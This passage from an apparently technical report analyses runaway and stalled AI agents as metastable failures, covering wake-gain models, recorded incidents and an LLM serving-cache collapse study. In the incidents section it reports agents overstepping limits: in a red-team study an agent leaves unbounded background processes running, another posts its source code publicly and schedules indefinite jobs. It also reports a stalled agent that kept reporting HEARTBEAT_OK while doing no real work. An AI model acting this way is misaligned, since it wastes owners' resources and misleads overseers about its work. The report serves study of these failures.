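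Context growth can also make an agent more vulnerable by lowering its capacity. Suppose a rate limit allows a million tokens an hour and each run uses 50,000, so the agent can complete 20 runs an hour, as in the example. If longer histories raise the average to 100,000 tokens, it can complete only 10. The threshold gain falls from 0.7 to 0.4, and an agent with a normal gain of 0.4 has no spare capacity. If a backlog lengthens the history, for instance because each run discusses all the overdue tasks, the resulting loss of capacity is a sustaining effect, as it was with garbage collection at Twitter.

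### How much external work is safe

Huang and colleagues proved that a server system cannot have a metastable failure if its normal load is below its normal capacity divided by the maximum amplification. The maximum amplification is the largest factor by which feedback can multiply the load, times the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. Under this condition, once the trigger has gone, even the most amplified load is smaller than the most reduced capacity, so the system recovers. For the database that can serve 300 queries a second, with retries that can double the load, this gives the stable limit of 150 queries a second.

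Applying the theorem to wakes is an analogy, but the balance equation gives the same limit. If m is the highest gain an agent can reach, external work is amplified by at most 1/(1 − m) once activity has settled. The safe rate of external work is then anything below c(1 − m):

| Highest gain | Lowest capacity | Safe rate of external wakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20 runs an hour | Below 12 an hour |
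| 0.8 | 20 runs an hour | Below 4 an hour |
| 0.8 | 10 runs an hour, because of context growth | Below 2 an hour |
| 1 or more | Any | None |

The example agent receives 6 external wakes an hour, so it is safe if its gain can never exceed 0.4 and vulnerable if the gain can reach 0.8. The last row matches Huang and colleagues' remark that a system with no cap on retries has no stable region, which is also true of an agent with no cap on follow-up tasks.

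A simulated server in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* can handle 10 requests a second, and clients retry up to three times, so a request can arrive four times. The theorem therefore guarantees safety only below 2.5 requests a second, which is a conservative limit. In the simulation, the server stayed overloaded after a spike when the normal load was 9.5 but recovered quickly when the operators' throttle reduced the load to 8. Work above the safe rate puts an agent at risk, but it may take a large burst to cause a failure.

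### Metastable failure or endless loop

Some runaway agents are just in an infinite loop, and calling them metastable explains nothing. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) defines an infinite agentic loop as a feedback path that no effective bound covers. An agent that sets two reminders in every run has such a loop from the first day.

The objection fails when the gain or the capacity depends on the agent's state. In the burst example, the backlog can grow even if every chain of wakes ends. Suppose software stops each chain after five rounds of follow-ups. At a gain of 0.8, each external wake still leads to about 3.7 runs, so 6 external wakes an hour require 22 runs an hour, and the agent can complete only 20. A search for unbounded loops would find nothing. A limit of three rounds would reduce the requirement to about 18 runs an hour and let the backlog drain.

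A test from Haeberlen's paper separates the cases. Take two identical copies of a system, give one of them a shock, and then send both the same work. If there is some pattern of later work under which their outputs keep differing for ever, the shock has put that copy into a metastable state. The state is weakly metastable if a suitable later input, such as a pause in the work, can bring the system back. It is strongly metastable if no later input can. The table applies the idea to the example agent, with 6 external wakes an hour and a capacity of 20 runs:

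| Gain | Copy without a burst | Copy after a burst of 12 | What ends the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.4 | No lasting backlog | Drains in two hours | Nothing needed |
| 0.4, or 0.8 when more than ten wakes wait | No lasting backlog | Grows by 2 an hour | A temporary cut in work, or a lower gain |
| 0.4, or 1.2 when more than ten wakes wait | No lasting backlog | Grows by 10 an hour | Deleting the waiting wakes, or a lower gain |
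| Always 0.8 | Grows by 2 an hour | Grows by 2 an hour | A permanent cut in work, or a lower gain |
| Always 1.2 | Grows by 10 an hour once a backlog forms | Grows by 10 an hour | A lower gain |

Only the second and third rows show metastable failures, and only the third is the strong kind. In the last two rows, the burst does not change how fast the backlog grows, so operators would waste time looking for a trigger.

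Haeberlen's paper proves that every metastable system in its model contains a feedback cycle, but feedback alone doesn't make a system metastable. The paper's counterexample is an ordinary queue, whose length depends on its earlier length but which has no metastable state. *Inside the Trap* (2026) traces the study of metastable states to early work on shared computers and radio-style channels, which could settle into either a good or a bad state under the same demand.

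A developer fixes an endless loop by correcting its stopping condition, but in a metastable failure, changing the order of work may be enough. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that a server caught in a retry storm can recover without turning clients away if it handles original requests before retries. An agent could likewise handle external wakes before self-generated ones. If only late external work raises the gain, the 12 extra wakes in the example would clear in under an hour, because the agent can complete 14 more external wakes an hour than arrive. The gain would then return to normal, and the leftover self-generated work would drain. If late self-generated work also raises the gain, this order protects users from delays but may not end the growth.

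### What researchers have measured

The closest published figures for a gain come from Moltbook, the social network for agents. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) studied its first week. In threads with at least one comment, a post received an average of 5.57 direct replies, a comment on the post received 0.153, and a reply to that comment received 0.008, so discussions died out quickly. Applying the 1/(1 − m) formula to replies, Eziz estimated 6.6 comments per thread, close to the observed 6.43. This is only a consistency check, since both numbers come from the same threads. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports a lower average of 0.07 replies per comment.

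When an agent did reply to a comment, the median delay was 4.55 seconds. If the gain rose to 1.2 at that pace, activity would double about every 17 seconds until it reached a limit. With half an hour between rounds, doubling would take almost two hours.

A low average can hide a few very busy threads. In the 11.25 million Moltbook comments covered by *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), only 6.6% answered another comment, but 0.16% of the posts held 52.8% of all comments, mostly short formulaic replies from a handful of bots. The reply counts may understate the gain, because if a bot responded to new comments by commenting on the post again, its comment would be recorded as a reply to the post. The counts also measure replies rather than wakes. Eziz could not observe the agents' heartbeats, so it is unclear whether a comment woke an agent or was already there when a timer woke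 it.

Nobody has published the gain of a deployed always-on agent's own wakes, or the share of its wakes that are self-generated. Nobody knows how the gain changes during an outage or with a long backlog, or how large a burst would push a real agent into metastable failure. The production data in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* include 2,386 sessions of an agent similar to OpenClaw, but the analysis covers the agent's web fetches, not what woke it. Dong and colleagues switched off scheduled wakes in their experiments to avoid large bills. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the stored conditions under which an agent acts on its own "barely studied".

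An operator who records the chain of causes from each wake back to an external event could measure the gain by dividing the number of self-generated wakes by the number of runs that could have caused them. Grouping the runs by backlog length and calculating the gain for each group would show whether it rises as the backlog grows.

Without lineage, the timing of wakes gives a rougher estimate of the gain. *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) estimates the same quantity, called the branching ratio, from counts of events in successive periods. The method works because events that cause one another arrive in clusters, which makes the counts vary more. In a Hawkes process with gain m, the variance of counts over long periods is 1/(1 − m)² times the mean, or 2.8 times at a gain of 0.4 and 25 times at 0.8. Outside changes can also produce clusters, so the bankruptcy study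 tries to remove the effect of the economic cycle. The estimate would be too high for an agent that receives most of its email during office hours, and regular timers could make it too low.

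## Recorded cases of runaway and stalled agents

There are no published measurements of a deployed agent's gain, so the evidence on runaway activity consists mostly of incidents, many of them reported by the person who paid the bill. An incident could be a metastable failure if it had a temporary trigger that ended, the activity continued afterwards, and the same agent, with the same instructions and external work, would have stayed healthy without the trigger. Most recorded cases fail the first condition, because their cause was a standing instruction or a missing limit that was there before the activity began.

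### Four attempts to start a loop

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of looping agents. For two weeks, twenty researchers talked to a group of OpenClaw agents and tried to make them misbehave. The agents ran around the clock on separate virtual machines, with their own memory and email accounts. They could run commands freely and rewrite their own instructions, and they used the chat service Discord to message people and each other.

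The looping experiments began with a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took down one of them, Flux. In fact, a user had been prompting the agents every few messages to write more. External work sustained the conversation, so it would probably have stopped if the user had left. A record of each message's lineage would have immediately shown the owner that the user was keeping the conversation going.

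The researchers made four attempts to cause a real loop. In the first, someone other than the owner asked an agent called Ash to look for recently changed files and keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file, checked again at increasingly long intervals for about three minutes, reported that the files were stable and stopped.

Ash was next asked to write the time of its last check into its HEARTBEAT.md file and also to watch that file for signs of going out of date, so every check would change the file being checked. This could have trapped Ash in a loop, but it avoided that by writing two small programs, one to update the file and one to monitor it. It left both running in the background with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly listed wasted resources and processes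 that would be hard to stop later. It then offered to build a larger version and left the first two programs running. Shell scripts like these ordinarily make no model calls, so a monitor that counted only wakes or tokens would have missed them.

In the third attempt, the researcher asked Ash to compare notes with Flux on Discord. Flux received its own earlier messages as well as Ash's, and treated them as coming from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash described the mistake accurately but did nothing about it. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion on its own and ended the conversation.

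Only the fourth attempt produced a lasting exchange. The researcher instructed both agents to act as relays, each responding to the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question. They kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. During the exchange, they took on a project nobody had asked for, a protocol for coordinating agents. Flux also scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash, which could have kept waking Flux after the conversation ended.

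The relay used 60,000 tokens over nine days, or less than 7,000 a day, whereas half-hourly checks in a single growing conversation could use about two million a day. The 60,000 figure probably covers only the messages and leaves out the context that the models reprocess each time.

The request that started the relay gave Ash and Flux a new instruction to answer every message, and they followed it. Each message was meant to bring one reply, which fixed the gain at 1. The relay passes all three questions, since one message started it, the activity continued for days afterwards, and the agents would have stayed quiet without that message. It also passes Haeberlen's comparison of two identical copies, because the copy that received the request would keep posting and the other would not. But by that standard, an agent that has agreed to send a daily weather report is in a metastable state too.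 The comparison comes from servers, where a burst of requests doesn't change the program's rules. A request to an agent can add a rule, so the comparison is useful only if both copies have the same instructions afterwards.

Damage can also last without a loop to maintain it. In another of the team's experiments, the email server stopped working after a researcher emailed about ten attachments of about 10 megabytes each. If the attachments filled the server's storage, it would stay full after the last email arrived, but it would not produce more email.

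### Conversations that go on all night

Two agents in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) kept each other talking without any attacker. They ran a small shop in the company's offices, one as shopkeeper and the other as chief executive, and the shopkeeper had to report to the executive in a shared chat channel. Staff sometimes woke up to find that the two had been chatting all night and had drifted from sales to "eternal transcendence". According to the agents' own messages, one such session lasted 12 hours and 47 minutes, but this may be wrong, since the agents also claimed in those messages to have an infinite sales pipeline across four continents.

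In one exchange, the executive announced an "ultimate final achievement" and the shopkeeper answered with an "ultimate final response", but such words do not stop the software from delivering the next message. Ash had the same problem in the study by Shapira and colleagues. Under pressure from an angry researcher, it wrote more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, then responded again whenever someone new addressed it. It could not mute a channel or halt its own processing.

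Anthropic eventually curbed the overnight talk with firmer prompts. It doesn't mention an outage or burst of work that set the talk off, so the simplest explanation is that the conversation had no limit. But the long chats happened only on some nights, so the conversation may have had two stable states, quiet and busy, with an unusual message tipping it from one into the other. Comparing the logs of quiet and busy nights would show whether that happened.

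The account of the most expensive case is second-hand. In *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, Anhaia describes four agents that ran up a $47,000 bill over eleven days in 2025, and says the team learned of it from the monthly invoice. *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* credits the story to an engineer named Teja Kusireddy, but describes two agents asking each other questions and a team that discovered the bill on a dashboard. Because the retellings disagree about the number of agents, they cannot support a detailed diagnosis. Still, eleven days of unattended spending points to a missing limit, whatever started the exchange.

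A high message count is also not enough to show that an agent kept waking itself. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave OpenClaw access to Apple's iMessage. He said it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also wrote to random contacts. The agent could have sent them all in one long run, without any self-generated wakes, or each message could have led to a reply or an error that woke it again.

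### A heartbeat that ran away and one that stalled

An OpenClaw user describes a small runaway in *OpenClaw Heartbeat Gone Wrong* (2026). It is one person's report, but it includes enough detail to check. Between 02:47 and 05:24 on 29 March 2026, the agent produced 21 responses and made 19 tool calls. It read files, ran commands and edited its memory while nobody was watching. The episode used 2.4 million tokens and cost $1.29, about 43 times what the owner expected to pay for a whole day. (The report also lists 4.3 million prompt tokens, which cannot be right if the total was 2.4 million.)

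The owner traces the episode to three files. HEARTBEAT.md contained a template comment but no tasks. A general instructions file required the agent to find tasks proactively rather than simply return HEARTBEAT_OK. A third file required a status check after every response and archiving once the session passed 200,000 tokens. The owner believes these two rules created a feedback loop, because status checks and archiving both enlarged the context, which led to more archiving.

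The owner's figures cast doubt on that loop. Only two of the 19 tool calls were status checks. The heartbeat ran in the main conversation, which held about 138,000 tokens at the time. Rereading it for each of 21 responses would use about 2.9 million tokens, so the ordinary size of the conversation is enough to explain the bill. The log also shows only two incoming messages, so it seems that a couple of heartbeats started long runs and there was no rapid chain of wakes.

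The agent was following standing instructions and nothing temporary had gone wrong, so the same files would probably have produced similar behaviour the next night. The owner wrote HEARTBEAT_OK into the empty checklist, deleted the other two rules and moved the heartbeat to a small local model that starts a fresh session each time. The server then sat idle for over half an hour with the heartbeat and all scheduled jobs switched off, and made no paid model calls, which suggests that no hidden loop remained.

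*When Agent Loops Stop Moving* describes the opposite problem, an agent that stalled. Its owner entered an OpenClaw agent in a programming contest for the Solana blockchain and left it to choose, build and promote a project. At every heartbeat, or scheduled run, the agent was supposed to check announcements and the contest forum, build, save its code and note any lessons. It did this for a while, but later it only checked the number of replies and the status of a poll, then reported HEARTBEAT_OK. The scheduled runs continued and nothing crashed, but the project stopped improving until the owner asked the agent what it had been doing and gave it new direction.

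In server terms, throughput held up while goodput fell close to zero. According to the owner, the agent had no measure of whether the project was improving, so checking for news was enough to satisfy its instructions. The stall could also have sustained itself. If the heartbeats shared one conversation, each quiet check gave the model another example of doing nothing, which could have made the next quiet check more likely. Clearing the transcript partway through the stall while keeping the same instructions would test this. If the old checks were sustaining the stall, the agent should start building again.

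### A welcome message every minute

nerudek_vibecoder (2026), in *400 Million Tokens Burned Overnight*, gives a first-hand account of a larger incident, and it is the likeliest candidate here for a metastable failure. On 24 May 2026, a coordinating agent detected a new agent on another computer and sent it a welcome message with setup documents. The new agent's connection was unstable. Each time it dropped off the network and came back, the coordinator treated it as a new arrival and welcomed it again, every 60 to 90 seconds. A bridge program forwarded each message to the software running the agents, which started a fresh session and loaded the full instructions, memory and list of tools.

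In about 15 hours, the system made 5,080 requests and read about 400 million tokens, compared with about 100 million on a normal heavy day. The developer paid the provider DeepSeek $22.97 and estimated that the same tokens would have cost about $1,245 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. According to the post, a new session started 5,080 times, but one message every 60 to 90 seconds is only 600 to 900 messages in 15 hours. Each message therefore led to roughly six to eight requests, presumably because a session makes several model calls.

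Every session stayed within its own token limit, so the limit did not stop the loop. Killing the bridge did not stop it either, because the operating system restarted the bridge. The developer ended the loop by unloading the bridge, and later changed it to ignore duplicate welcome messages.

The system had worked before the new agent appeared, so it would probably have stayed healthy without the unstable connection. Whether this trigger ended is less clear. If the connection kept failing all night, each welcome was a response to a new disturbance, and the messages would have stopped once the connection stabilized. If the connection had recovered but the extra sessions kept making the new agent seem to vanish, for instance by overloading its computer, the loop was sustaining itself. The developer's diagram has an arrow from each response to another rediscovery, which would close the loop,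 but the post does not explain how a response could cause a rediscovery.

Useful work does not seem to have suffered either. The agents replied normally and completed their tasks, but they ran up a higher bill. This is a metastable failure only if money counts as the scarce capacity, which is reasonable for an agent with a fixed budget but stretches the original idea.

Metastable failure is also hard to diagnose when an agent reaches a usage limit. *AI Agents Are Burning Through Bills Overnight* collects several second-hand stories, including one of a single overnight command that led to about $6,000 in Claude usage. In another, a developer paid €100 for an automated process that returned 124 usage-limit notices and two actual test fixes. Almost all of that activity was useless, as in the overloaded database, but repeated failure is expected while a limit applies. The process would have been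 metastable only if its own attempts had kept it at the limit after the allowance should have returned.

| Case | Duration | Cost | How it ended | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash's background programs | No set end | Computing time | Ash left them running | Missing limit |
| Relay between Ash and Flux | At least nine days | About 60,000 tokens | The owner intervened after more than a week | Standing instruction with no limit |
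| Anthropic's shop agents | All night, on some nights | Not stated | Firmer prompts | Missing limit, with a second stable state possible |
| The $47,000 bill | Eleven days | $47,000 | The team saw the bill | Missing limit, on second-hand evidence |
| Empty checklist | Just over two and a half hours | $1.29 | The owner rewrote the instructions | Standing instructions |
| Contest agent | Several heartbeats | Lost progress | The owner gave new direction | Standing instructions that were too easy to satisfy |
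| Repeated welcome | About 15 hours | $22.97 | The developer unloaded the bridge | No check for duplicates; metastable if the connection had recovered |

### What agents do without a task

These incidents do not show how readily an agent makes work for itself without being asked. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, three times each. The prompt stated that the agent had no external task and could do what it wanted. The agent could store memories and send messages to a human operator, but could not otherwise act on the outside world. Whenever it finished a response, the software immediately restarted it with its last output as input, for exactly ten cycles.

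In all 18 runs, the agent kept itself busy in one of three ways. In seven, it set itself a project. One agent running OpenAI's o3 chose to study ant colonies, proposed a new search algorithm based on them, worked through the mathematics and wrote a program to test it. It had no way to run the program, so it traced the steps by hand and found four bugs. In four other runs, the agent designed experiments on its own thinking, such as predicting its next action and checking whether it had been right. In the remaining seven, it philosophised about its own nature. The choice depended heavily on the model. The agent set itself a project in all three GPT-5 runs and all three o3 runs, and philosophised in all three Claude Opus 4.1 runs.

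The experiment shows that models will use the time they are given, but it does not show that they would request more, because the software fixed the gain at 1 for ten cycles and the prompt required the agent to choose proactively what to explore. An agent that could choose whether to schedule its next cycle would provide a better test of runaway activity.

The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied could leave themselves tasks or schedule jobs, but they very rarely did so without explicit instructions. Instead, they asked people for detailed directions. Ash did this even though its owner had told it to act autonomously. Scheduled tasks often failed to run during the study, which may explain part of the result. But the researchers still didn't see agents setting themselves tasks after they upgraded OpenClaw on 10 February.

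The two studies are compatible. The agents seldom scheduled further wake-ups when the choice was theirs, but they always found something to do when software woke them with an open-ended prompt. This suggests that the self-generated work of such an agent depends largely on its prompt and its timer. Both studies used models from 2025 and early 2026. Newer models can work alone for much longer and may take more initiative.

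### Little response on Moltbook

Moltbook provides a much larger record of agents that could have triggered one another's activity. OpenClaw agents that join the network add a step to their heartbeat to fetch a shared instruction file from the site and follow it. The file initially specified a check-in every four hours, then every 30 minutes from 5 February 2026. If agents amplified each other's activity, discussions would develop long chains of replies.

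Discussions remained shallow after the first week too. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments collected over 40 days. In 85.6% of the threads with comments, no comment received a reply, and only 0.5% of threads reached a third level. Among accounts whose posts drew comments, 91.4% never commented in their own threads. Only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Eziz found that 9.6% of first-week comments received a direct reply, compared with 36% in a sample from Reddit, but cautions that moderation or the site's ranking of posts could also have kept replies rare.

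The shared timer did not produce synchronised bursts either. Eziz found only a faint four-hour rhythm in the comments, with a strength of 0.03 on a scale where 0 means activity is spread evenly over the cycle and 1 means it all falls at the same point.

Much of the volume probably came from programs that did not wait for a heartbeat. The median first comment arrived 55 seconds after the post, and an agent that checks in every half hour will not usually respond that quickly. The busiest of the long-lived accounts performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. In 39.5% of the threads with comments, a single account other than the post's author wrote more than half of them. A bot can generate a lot of activity this way without any other agent responding.

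Researchers who ran their own Moltbook agents controlled the pace even more tightly. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), a scheduled job woke each agent every 20 minutes to work through a seven-step checklist, starting with replies to any comments on its own posts. A week has 504 such intervals, and each agent completed about 400 sessions. When a session hit a rate limit or ran short of server resources, the researchers restarted it by hand. Failed sessions therefore had little chance to multiply and cause a metastable failure of the agents' own wakes.

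Changes to Moltbook's instruction file had larger effects than anything the agents did to each other. After the interval between check-ins was shortened from four hours to 30 minutes, the share of posts receiving any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0%. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this drop to new posts outpacing the agents' capacity to comment. Around 1 March, the site rewrote the file and added an instruction not to post just because time had passed. Posts then fell by 48%, from about 33,900 a day to 17,600.

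Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the fall directly to the new instruction, but their data cannot support that conclusion. They had only four days of data after the change, the rewrite altered several other instructions, and volume had more than doubled after a different change the week before. It is still plausible that the instruction reduced activity, because the owner of the runaway heartbeat had banned idle replies and got more activity than expected. A limit on new accounts offers somewhat better evidence. On 8 February, Moltbook restricted agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours, and their average number of first-day actions fell from about 33 to 4.

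## Persistent collapse in the servers that agents call

None of the recorded incidents includes a comparison run of the same agent on the same work without the disturbance. Lu and colleagues made that kind of comparison for a server that runs language models in a November 2026 study. They gave the server the same agent sessions with and without a ten-minute surge of extra ones. A session is one task from its first model call to its last, much like a single run of an always-on agent. After a large enough surge, service stayed poor for the remaining hour of the test, although new sessions were arriving no faster than before the surge.

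### Prefix caching and the loop it allows

A server handles a model call in two phases. During prefill it processes the whole prompt and computes an intermediate result for every token, and during decode it generates the reply one token at a time. Because an agent resends the whole conversation with each call, usually only the last exchange is new. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that with prefix caching, the server keeps the intermediate results from earlier calls and processes only the new text. The old text has to match exactly from the start, so a change near the beginning forces the server to recompute everything after it.

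Agents depend on prefix caching more than chatbots do because they send long prompts and receive short replies. *CacheWise* (2026) analyses real Claude Code sessions and finds that without reuse, the ratio of prompt tokens processed to tokens generated would be about 21 times that of chatbots. In the recordings that Lu and colleagues used, the median prompt had 25,600 tokens and the median reply had 160. About 98% of the prompt text had already appeared in the preceding call, so a cached prefix could cut the prefill work by a factor of up to 50.

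When the cache is full, the server evicts the prefixes that have gone unused the longest. These may belong to agents that are waiting for a tool to finish and will soon need them again.

A slowdown can make itself worse. A session closes only after its last call, so slower calls keep it open longer. New sessions keep arriving, so more are open at once and their contexts compete for cache space. The server evicts some contexts and has to recompute each one when its agent calls again. The extra prefill delays other calls, which keeps sessions open even longer.

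The average number of open sessions equals the arrival rate times the average duration (Little's law). Lu and colleagues started with 42 open sessions and 3.3 arrivals a minute, which implies that a session lasted about 13 minutes. If slower calls doubled that time, 84 sessions would be open and would need about twice as much cache.

### The surge experiment

The researchers replayed 216 recordings of agents working on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The server ran an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with one graphics processor for prefill and another for decode. Each session sent its next call only after the previous answer had arrived and the recorded tool time had passed, so a slow server could delay a session but not change what it did.

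Without a surge, answers began after about 0.2 seconds, and the cache hit rate, the share of prompt text that the server found in its cache, was 0.95. The server recovered within twenty minutes from a surge of 33%, or about 11 extra sessions over ten minutes. After a surge of 100%, or about 33 extra sessions, its performance kept getting worse even once arrivals had returned to 3.3 a minute. The hit rate fell to 0.27, and the median wait for an answer to begin rose to about a minute. Goodput for sessions that arrived in the following hour was 17 an hour, compared with 138 without a surge.

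The server still completed 80% as many calls as in the run without a surge, but goodput fell by about 88%. Lu and colleagues counted a session toward goodput only if it took no more than four times as long as on an idle server and met a target for output speed. Sessions that arrived after the surge took 1.8 to 6.1 times as long as without it. A different limit would change the size of the drop, but the collapse also shows in the hit rate and the median wait, which don't depend on a limit.

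A separate experiment tested whether leftover sessions were sustaining the failure. For ten minutes, the researchers added short sessions at four times the base rate. By the end of this burst, about 110 sessions were open, 65 of them from the burst. In one run, the researchers then ended all the burst sessions, and service returned to normal within two minutes. In the other, they let the burst sessions finish, which took up to 25 more minutes. The hit rate recovered briefly as the last of these sessions ended, but ordinary sessions had piled up by then. Sixty-five minutes after the burst, 2.4 times as many ordinary sessions were open as in a run without a burst.

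The leftover burst sessions therefore kept the failure going at first, and later the delayed ordinary sessions did. Ending the burst sessions worked because the researchers did it immediately. An hour later, none would have remained, and operators would have had to interrupt or hold back ordinary work.

Lu and colleagues appear to have run each of these hardware tests only once, but other groups have since reported the same collapse. *Inside the Trap* reports 30 test runs in which a burst of 200 artificial sessions hit the server. In all of them, the server was getting no cache hits at the end of the run, more than two hours after the burst, while every matching run without the burst stayed healthy. The tests covered two serving programs, two types of graphics processor and two models, though they reused the same few arrival patterns. Huang and Liu (2026), in *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*,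 found no lasting collapse when they switched prefix caching off, which is strong evidence that the cache is part of the cause.

Slow tool calls can trigger a collapse even without extra work. *Inside the Trap* tested this by making every tool call take 30 seconds longer for half an hour, without adding any sessions, and the server collapsed in all three runs. When the slowdown lasted 15 minutes, the server collapsed in one of three runs. A slow website or database that many agents use could therefore trigger a lasting failure in the model server.

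### Why ordinary gauges gave little warning

Before the surge, the server was using only a twelfth of its prefill capacity, but the amount of prefill each call requires depends on the cache hit rate. When that rate fell from 0.95 to 0.27, the uncached share of the prompts rose almost 15-fold, from 5% to 73%. Measured prefill work rose from 2,500 tokens a second to between 28,000 and 35,000, around the server's limit of 31,000. Applying Huang and colleagues' theorem on safe server loads would have revealed the danger, because it compares capacity with the load after amplification.

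Queue length and memory use also looked healthy. These gauges count only calls in progress, not sessions waiting for a tool, whose contexts still need space in the cache. The hit rate was a late signal. It slipped from 0.95 to 0.80 as the open sessions' contexts grew, then dropped to about 0.3 once their total size reached roughly twice that of the cache. Lu and colleagues call this drop the cache cliff. Operators can anticipate it by tracking the total size of open contexts relative to the cache.

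After the collapse, the decode processor's memory was 97% full, but the processor was generating text for only half as many requests as in the healthy run. Requests still waiting for prefill had reserved two thirds of the memory. An operator who saw only that the memory was nearly full might have added decode machines, which would not have enlarged the cache that had failed.

### The fluid model

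To explain when a surge does lasting damage, Lu and colleagues treat the open sessions as a fluid that flows in and out continuously:

dN/dt = λ − X(N)/K.

Here N is the number of open sessions, λ is the rate at which new ones arrive, X(N) is the rate at which the server completes calls when N sessions are open, and K is the average number of calls in a session. The recordings average about 33 calls, so at 3.3 new sessions a minute the server must complete about 109 calls a minute to keep N steady.

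X(N) rises at first because more open sessions make more calls. If the sessions' contexts outgrow the cache before another limit applies, X(N) then falls because each call needs more prefill. The completion rate can therefore match the same arrival rate at two values of N. The lower value is stable, since a few extra sessions raise the completion rate and N drops back. The higher value is a tipping point, above which completions fall behind arrivals and N keeps growing. A surge that pushes N past this point causes a metastable failure. The wake model has a similar tipping point, but in that model a long backlog raises the gain and capacity stays fixed.

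The model also indicates which part of the server will fail first. The cache gives way before the decode memory if

C ≲ D/(2f),

where C is the cache size, D is the decode memory and f is the fraction of open sessions that the server is working on at any moment. With the cache of 1.09 million tokens and the decode memory of 1.66 million in the surge experiment, the cache fails first unless more than about three quarters of the open sessions are in service at once. Slow tools lower f and so make a cache failure more likely. The median tool gap in the recordings was only 0.42 seconds. Pauses in the production sessions that *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* describes ranged from seconds to whole nights.

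Lu and colleagues compared the model's classifications with 36 simulated deployments, which differed in their mix of machines, cache size and tool times. The cache was the first limit in 17 deployments, and the model flagged all of them. It also flagged 8 of the 19 in which decode was the first limit, so about a third of its warnings were false. Because the model and the simulator used the same processing times, the comparison tests whether a short calculation can replace a long simulation, and is weaker evidence of how well either matches a real server.

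Other simulations varied only what happened after the surge. One deployment could handle 12 sessions a minute before ordinary overload and was receiving 6 when a 300% surge hit. In all three repetitions, it recovered if arrivals then fell to 1.2 a minute but stayed stuck if they fell only to 2.4, which is 60% below the normal load.

These simulations also contradicted the fluid model's assumption that the hit rate depends only on how much context is open now. With open contexts at 1.6 to 1.7 times the cache size, the simulated hit rate was between 0.81 and 0.93 in runs without a surge but only 0.26 to 0.37 after a collapse. The hit rate was lower after the collapse because the server had already evicted the prefixes that returning sessions needed.

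*Inside the Trap* found that the equation can also mispredict how fast the backlog grows. If a collapsed server completes 80% as many calls as before, the equation gives about 2.6 finished sessions a minute against 3.3 arrivals, so N should grow by about 40 an hour. On the servers in that study, where every call missed the cache, the backlog grew on average at only two thirds of the rate this kind of calculation predicts. As the gaps between a session's calls lengthen, a larger share of the calls come from young sessions, whose short contexts take less work to recompute, so more sessions finish than predicted. But when nearly every session had exactly 20 calls, fewer finished than predicted.

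This matters to an operator deciding how far to cut arrivals. In three runs, the researchers cut arrivals below the rate at which the collapsed server had been finishing sessions, and none had recovered an hour and three quarters later. The equation explains well why there is a tipping point, but it is a poor guide to how fast the server declines or how large a cut will end the decline.

### BASIN

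Lu and colleagues used the model to design BASIN, a controller meant to keep open contexts within the available cache. When a session makes its first call, BASIN uses the task text and prompt length to predict how large the session's context will become. It reserves that much space from the start, because a session that fits in the cache now may not fit twenty calls later. If the reservations would exceed the budget, the new session waits outside the server. Sessions that have already started run to the end.

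BASIN ranks sessions by arrival time plus a delay of one second for every 30 tokens of predicted context. A session predicted to need 60,000 tokens gets a delay of about 33 minutes, and one predicted to need 15,000 gets about 8 minutes. The smaller session therefore goes first if it arrives less than 25 minutes after the larger one. Later arrivals cannot overtake the larger session indefinitely, because its rank never changes.

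The controller also stores prefixes in idle decode memory and gives the space back when running requests need it. If arrivals outpace the server's completions for a long period, BASIN drops waiting sessions, starting with the lowest-ranked.

Only part of this design has run on real machines. The hardware prototype ranks sessions by arrival time alone and counts their current contexts, without predictions. Its main tests used four H200 graphics processors, one for prefill and three for decode. The strongest competing system in the hardware tests was Continuum, which prioritises sessions already in progress and protects their prefixes during tool calls. The baseline, HiCache, extends the cache into the computer's main memory.

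| | Hardware prototype | Full design in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Arrival time | Arrival time and predicted context |
| Space counted for each session | Current context | Predicted largest context |
| Surge scenarios | Four | Six |
| Goodput compared with the strongest rival | 1.20 to 1.70 times | 1.20 to 2.05 times |
| Goodput compared with HiCache alone | 2.35 to 3.59 times | 3.13 to 4.17 times in the three scenarios with three decode machines |

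The server with HiCache alone collapsed in all four hardware scenarios despite its extra memory. *CONCUR* (2026), which had earlier described cache thrashing in batches of agents, limits how many agents run at once. In one hardware scenario, Lu and colleagues' version of it tightened the limit only after the hit rate had fallen to 0.33, and recovery was slow. BASIN acts earlier because it also counts the contexts of sessions that are waiting for tools. On a pair of H100 processors where decode was the bottleneck, BASIN barely improved on Continuum, with 56.7 good sessions an hour against 55.3.

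The simulated results deserve less confidence. The simulator's goodput was within 12% of the measured value in six hardware runs not used to calibrate it, but for one rival on a second set of coding tasks, it predicted 2.6 times the measured goodput. The evidence that BASIN can rescue a server already in collapse also comes only from simulation, where BASIN took 103 to 128 minutes to bring the number of open and waiting sessions down to 60. In hardware tests reported in *Inside the Trap*, a simpler control, a fixed cap on open sessions, rescued the server in all nine runs without turning anyone away.

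### From sessions to wakes

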